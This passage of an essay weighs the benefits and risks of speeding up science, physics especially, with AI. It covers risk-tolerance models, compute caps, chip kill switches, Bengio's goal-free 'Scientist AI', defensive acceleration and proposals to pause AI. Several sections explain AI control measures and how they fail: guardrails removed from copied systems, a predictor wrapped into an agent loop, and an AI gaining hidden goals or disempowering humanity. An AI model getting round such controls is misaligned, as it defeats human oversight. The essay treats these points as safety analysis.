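Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jack Clark (2026) quotes the line in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. But if nobody builds superintelligence, people die one at a time and leave children behind, whereas an AI that killed everyone would also end humanity.

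That difference does not affect Bostrom's calculation, which counts only people now alive. If a person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 400 with it, and all years are equally valuable, the threshold formula gives a highest acceptable risk of 1 − 40/400, or 90 percent. Bostrom concludes that even high chances of catastrophe are "often worth accepting" for people now alive.

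He varies several assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. A person may value later years less than earlier ones, or get less out of each extra year as life gets longer. If the value of a life rises only with the square root of its length, the threshold in the example falls from 90 to 68 percent. Life after superintelligence might also be much better than life now, which would raise the threshold. He favours an earlier date when he gives extra weight to the worst off.

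All this compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence at all. To decide whether to wait another year, people have to compare the safety they would gain with the number who would die in the meantime. If d is the present risk, m is a person's chance of dying during the year, and x is the amount by which a year's work would lower the risk, that person should wait if

x > m(1 − d)/(1 − m).

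This ignores the value of the year itself, which is small beside several centuries.

About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If the risk from AI is 20 percent, the average person should wait if another year of research would lower that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. An 80-year-old, with perhaps a 6 percent chance of dying within the year, should wait only if it would fall by more than about 5 points. If McAleese is right that research lowers the risk by one point a year, even the average person alive today would do better to wait, at least at first. Waiting would become less worthwhile for them as they grew older and their chance of dying rose.

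Whether Bostrom's approach supports speed therefore depends on how fast safety research is progressing. He expects a long delay to be a mistake because the easiest safety improvements come first, and once they are made, further waiting adds little safety while people keep dying.

Bostrom does not present this as his final view on what humanity should do. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. According to the forum version, he had also planned to work out which date would make an existential catastrophe least likely. He left this out to keep the paper from growing even longer, though it matters more than the paper's own calculation to anyone who cares about future generations.

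### When progress brings the end closer

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord argues that even if we count future generations, whether progress should be faster depends on what eventually ends humanity.

If everything people will ever achieve happened one year sooner, the benefit would depend on how humanity ends. If an outside event ends humanity on a fixed date, people skip a year like this one and gain an extra year at the highest level of achievement they ever reach. But if humanity is ended by something people invent, that invention also arrives a year sooner, and humanity exists for one year less.

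Suppose a year of life today is worth 1 and humanity's last year would be worth 10. Advancing progress by a year gains 9 if humanity's end date stays fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. If people learned what dark matter is in 2040 instead of 2060, but humanity also ended 20 years earlier, they would have no more years of knowing the answer.

Ord thinks people know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that general progress is worth speeding up. But in this example the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so an even chance of each would still favour speed. His argument is a stronger case against speed if life stops improving long before the end, or if speed makes a catastrophe more likely rather than just earlier.

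Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is compatible with Ord's. They find that if a catastrophe is eventually certain, speed doesn't change its probability. Ord adds that faster progress would give people less time before it happened.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy tries to measure the benefits and dangers of faster science as a whole. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner. It also brings forward a "time of perils", when new knowledge of biology lets people with bad intentions cause pandemics that are deadlier and more frequent than natural ones. Clancy based his estimate of this danger on the 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists were far more worried than superforecasters.

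He finds that the benefits of science are much larger than the harm if the dangers stop short of ending civilization. When he includes the possibility that civilization ends, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes and how much one values the distant future.

Suppose, as a rough example, that a year of scientific progress raises income by $100 per person for the next fifty years, or $5,000 in total, and that it brings forward one year of extra danger. If we value a life at $10 million, extra pandemics that kill one person in 10,000 cost an average of $1,000 per person, so faster science is worthwhile. An extra one in 1,000 chance of extinction costs $10,000 per person, which is more than the $5,000 gain. If future generations count too, a far smaller chance of extinction would outweigh the gain.

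Clancy's results apply less to physics than to biology, because new fundamental laws would probably have few practical uses, good or bad. His model is also about deliberate pandemics rather than AI that escapes human control. He does point out, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period.

### How the models compare

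The models disagree about speed partly because they count different things:

| Model | What it values | What it assumes about risk | Verdict on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Consumption and length of life | Using AI brings a chance of extinction, and doing without it brings none | With γ at 2, accept up to about 5% for growth alone or 29% if lives double in length |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Consumption, and humanity's long-run survival | Both existing technology and new inventions can be dangerous | Faster is usually safer for state risk, but the effect on transition risk is unclear |
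| McAleese | Avoiding existential catastrophe | Risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by about one point a year | Delay, as long as other risks grow more slowly than that |
| Clancy | Income and health | New biology makes deliberate pandemics worse | Faster, unless the chance that civilization ends is too high |
| Ord | The total value of humanity's future | Progress may or may not bring forward humanity's end | Unknown until people understand that connection better |
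| Bostrom | Length and quality of life for people now alive | Research lowers the risk from AI, but people die while they wait | Often fast, with a short pause before full use |

None of these models gives separate weight to knowledge of fundamental physics, though Ord's idea of value is broad enough to include it. Aaronson's Faust parameter does put a value on this kind of knowledge, but it is one person's rough judgement rather than the result of a model.

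Knowledge is easy to add to Jones's model. Suppose that knowing the answers to the great questions would make each year of life 2 percent better than today, and that people would have those answers immediately with AI or in twenty years without it. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. Halving the death rate raises it to 29 percent.

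## Can science be sped up with less risk?

In the models of acceptable risk, AI is a single technology that people can build faster or slower. But people can also choose what kind of AI to build and which research to speed up first, and they can try to revive physics without superintelligence. Some physicists want help from AI and also want governments to ban its most powerful form.

### Tools instead of artificial scientists

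Anthony Aguirre has good reasons to want faster progress in physics. He is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics. He also runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a system would act without supervision and do many kinds of task at least as well as the best people. AlphaFold excels at one task but does not act on its own, while a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre would let companies build systems like these, and some that combine two of the properties, but none with all three. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI".

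He thinks scientists would lose surprisingly little. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online version, he writes that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because "we have those!"

Aguirre would enforce the limit mainly by restricting computing power. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any company had used to train a model when he wrote. They would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. Companies that combined all three properties anyway would have to pay for any harm their systems did, even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

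Only a few companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check the chips more easily than software. Each chip could carry a secret digital key and stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 150 kilometres from the sender.

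The caps would become less effective as software improved. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition falls 2.5-fold every year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, after five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what takes almost 10²⁹ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, and they would eventually affect fairly ordinary computers.

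Specialised tools can also be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe making a program search for toxic molecules, which it normally avoided. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Aguirre's own answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe".

### Whether physics needs general AI

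Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, makes a similar distinction. In *So Much News, So Little Time*, a blog post that Planet Musings (2026) carried in October, he writes that governments should ban the development and use of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, now. By AGI he means machines that can learn to do everything people can, but faster and better. He thinks they could kill or enslave a large part of humanity. But he expects specialised machines that surpass everyone at mathematics and physics to be very useful, as long as they can't also command a robot army or shut down the banks.

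Such a machine would be hard to build as a narrow tool, because fundamental physics lacks data comparable to what AlphaFold learned from. Aguirre accepts that some abilities may require a general system. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, he says he thinks it would be hard to make a program that writes poetry but not essays without giving it a general command of language.

Recent work in physics supports the same conclusion. Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visitor at OpenAI, used Astra to work on an old problem with simulating the Standard Model. Physicists simulate a theory by replacing space and time with a grid of points, but this works badly for theories that treat left-handed and right-handed particles differently, as the Standard Model does. Craig claims in his paper to have found a way around this. Woit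 notes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never written about such grids before and used AI to supply some of the missing expertise.

If the 123-page paper is right, physicists may be able to calculate much more from the laws they already know. A system that knew only particle physics might have been enough for this, but nobody had built one, so Craig used a general model. On the day OpenAI released that model, the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban on AGI might therefore take away the tool that physicists find most useful.

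Developers could instead use a powerful general model to train smaller ones that each cover only one science. Physicists would then have an assistant with no knowledge of viruses or hacking. But somebody would have to build and guard the general model first.

Physicists could more easily do without autonomous AI. In the account Anthropic published, Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 throughout a calculation in particle theory and finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Claude produced more than 110 drafts and made enough careless mistakes that Schwartz found his expertise essential for checking its work. This is one paper, and the one-year figure is his own estimate, but it suggests that theorists could keep much of the speed while supervising every step.

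Supervision would still limit the pace, because people can only read so fast. Aguirre also expects companies will not give up AI autonomy voluntarily. He told Clearer Thinking that the market mostly pushes them toward it, so any restriction would have to come from governments.

### An AI that explains and predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to remove the AI's goals altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. It would have two main parts:

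- a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data
- an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities

The world model would keep many theories at once and weigh them by Bayes' rule. In a simple version,

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length).

A theory's length is the number of bits needed to write it down, so each extra bit halves its starting probability. If two theories fit the data equally well but one is ten bits shorter, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Physicists also prefer simple laws, for much the same reason. Bengio and his co-authors hope this preference will keep out theories that contain a hidden goal, because the goal would make the theory longer without helping it explain anything.

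A Scientist AI would also help people choose experiments. It would look for the ones with the highest expected information gain, which is

H(now) − average H(after the result),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that two theories of dark matter are equally likely. H is then 1 bit. If a detector would see a signal 90 percent of the time under the first theory and 10 percent of the time under the second, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. A detector that would see the same thing under both theories would gain nothing, however sensitive it was. People would run the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

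This would suit a field with many theories and very expensive experiments. But the AI can only compare theories that a human or machine has already thought of. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The AI could start from every published theory, but it might not find a better one.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, another program would label most text as something a person claimed rather than as a fact. The AI would then learn that people write about wanting power, but the AI would not learn to want it. A "Predictor" would estimate probabilities, an "Explainer" would suggest intermediate steps such as the outline of a proof, and a guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm.

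The most important rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Otherwise, an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could gain by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and his colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but the proof depends on certain assumptions. One is that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare, because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The 2026 paper also gives requirements for the labelling step rather than a finished method.

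Even a Predictor with no goals could help people pursue theirs. A criminal could ask how likely each of a thousand emails was to make a bank employee reveal a password, send the best one, and ask again after the reply. A short program could repeat these steps without human help, and together the program and the Predictor would behave like an agent.

Bengio does not deny this. The 2025 paper explains that feeding the AI's answers and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent, and the 2026 paper leaves deliberate misuse out of its safety argument. The guardrail should block the criminal's requests, but someone with a copy of the whole system could remove it. Scientist AI is therefore a response to the danger that AI acquires goals nobody chose, while dangerous knowledge would need other protections.

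### Protective technology first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of everything. The order matters because a vaccine, for example, is much more useful if it exists before the disease does. Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he doubted that people could block a tempting technology forever but thought they could influence which technologies came first.

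Speeding up research on defences first can reduce the risk. In the earlier example, a defence takes five years to invent and five to install, and the danger is ten years away at the normal pace of research. Making all research ten times faster leaves people unprotected for four and a half years. If only research on the defence becomes ten times faster, the defence is ready four and a half years before the danger arrives.

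Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralized or democratic. He wants people to build things that make attacks harder without giving anyone control over everyone else. His examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software, and tools that let the public add corrections to misleading posts. Most of these would be worth having even if no attack ever came, unlike worldwide surveillance.

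It is often hard to predict which discoveries will be protective. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had already used relativity to calculate the energy that nuclear fission releases. Number theory later became the basis of codes that protect bank accounts and military orders.

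The same research can also serve both purposes. A program that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a thief get in. Who benefits more may depend on who gets the program first, so developers could give it to the people who maintain important software months before anyone else. They wouldn't need to predict the distant future to do this.

Fundamental physics has no obvious place in such a programme, because new physical laws would probably neither protect nor threaten people. The important choice would be which AI to use for the research. A system that could only do physics would be acceptable, but one that could also design viruses would have to be held back until defences improved.

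Buterin doubts that defence will always be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests designing large AI computers to stop unless several international bodies renew permission every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

### Slowing the most advanced AI

Other people want the slowdown to begin now. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Aguirre's institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The Marketing AI Institute notes that the statement's signatories include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry, whose views otherwise differ widely.

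In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Axios. In a summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is much broader than the usual meaning. After Astra's near-perfect score on Raju's physics problems, a regulator might decide that Astra already comes close to meeting this definition.

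The other part of their definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what people fear, but nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition. A workable law would need to name warning signs that inspectors can measure beforehand, such as computing power or a system's ability to copy itself. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set clear rules.

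Amodei proposes slowing AI companies down rather than stopping them. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

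The usual objection to a pause is that somebody else will carry on. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the world gains only as much time as the next company needs to catch up. Every company might therefore prefer a general pause but keep going because it doesn't trust the others to stop, and the same is true of countries.

Aguirre argues that the United States and China must each first decide that superintelligence is bad for them, because nobody can control it. Then neither would be giving up something it wanted. He points out that armies have not tried to clone soldiers, although it is probably possible, because they don't want to. He admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing something they strongly want have a poor record. His plan therefore depends on persuading governments that winning the race would be worthless, but many officials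 still think the winner would dominate the world.

The White House accord that the leading AI companies signed on 29 September allows them to meet and agree on safety standards, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI #188*. This makes coordination easier, because competition law can make rivals wary of agreeing to slow down. The accord also calls for evaluators inside the companies, but it has no legal force.

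In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz reports that Jay Clayton now leads a new government task force on AI, and that a fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping companies inspect one another. Two weeks later, in *AI #191*, he discusses a leaked draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. He describes it as similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. If he is right, even a company that calls for slower progress may prefer milder rules than some legislators do.

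A pause in AI development would harm physics less than it would harm medicine. Theorists could keep using the AI models they have, and particle physicists will be waiting decades for a new collider anyway. But physicists would miss out on whatever better AI models could have contributed to new ideas, cheaper accelerators and better experiments.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States also has a public programme to speed up science with AI, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs many of the country's physics laboratories, leads it. The programme's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

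One of its goals is called "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos". The department's description, which Woit quotes in *Some Notes on AI*, imagines an AI that has absorbed the Standard Model. Such an AI could analyse data far faster, notice anomalies that might be new physics, and propose extensions of the model that agree with everything physicists have measured.

Woit thinks this "doesn't look at all promising". He gives no detailed reason and says his views on AI aren't based on expertise. His doubt seems most justified about the last part, because theorists have already proposed many extensions that agree with the data. The first two parts are more realistic, since particle detectors produce far more data than people can examine.

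In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). One will use AI in the search for muons that turn into electrons. The Standard Model, even with neutrino masses added, predicts that this happens too rarely for any experiment to see, so a few clear cases would prove that something is missing from the model. The project could give physicists new evidence as well as faster analysis.

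The programme is small by AI industry standards. Dubach notes that the $320 million announced in December 2025 is less than Meta spends on AI infrastructure in a week. The programme covers many sciences and has national security among its aims, so it doesn't favour protective research over dangerous research. People who worry about faster science in general would worry about much of it too.

Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who writes the blog 4gravitons, doubts in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) that AI will solve quantum gravity. If people asked a machine for the most useful model of the universe for some near-term goal, the answer would probably not involve high-energy theory at all. On this view, AI could make science as a whole much more productive without advancing fundamental physics, unless somebody pays for that research for its own sake.

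### Money, instruments and people

Governments and universities could also try to revive physics without waiting for better AI. If poor incentives are to blame, one remedy would be to give researchers more time and more freedom to fail. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) found that American biologists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent as similar scientists with ordinary government grants. They also had more failures, as one would expect if they took more risks.

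The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the grants. Also, biologists can often test a new idea within a few years, but a theorist with ten years of secure funding might find a better theory of quantum gravity and still have no way to test it.

New instruments would help with that, and some cost far less than a collider. Francis Halzen won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics for an idea he published in 1988. Physicists had hoped to detect neutrinos in deep water, where their rare collisions give off faint flashes of light, but waves and glowing sea creatures interfered. Halzen proposed melting holes in the Antarctic ice and lowering light detectors into them. According to Strassler's post on Planet Musings, the paper was very short and contained no mathematics. IceCube, the detector based on Halzen's idea, made a new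 kind of astronomy possible.

Very precise clocks are another possibility. In 2024 physicists at JILA used a laser to measure a change of state in the nucleus of thorium-229 about a million times more precisely than before. A clock based on this change could reveal tiny variations in the strength of the forces inside the nucleus, which some theories of dark matter predict. Even if it found nothing, it would rule out theories that no collider can test.

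The last remedy is more researchers. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from poor countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than those from rich countries with the same scores. Scholarships could safely bring some of this lost talent into science.

Adding researchers would speed up science only for a while if ideas keep getting harder to find. In Charles Jones's model, β measures how quickly that happens. With β equal to 3, doubling the number of researchers once and then keeping it fixed would raise the growth of knowledge from 2 to 4 percent a year, but growth would fall back to 2 percent after about eight years. Fundamental physics may benefit even less, because universities already train many more particle theorists than they can employ. Extra researchers would probably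 do more good building and running experiments than competing for the few jobs in theory.
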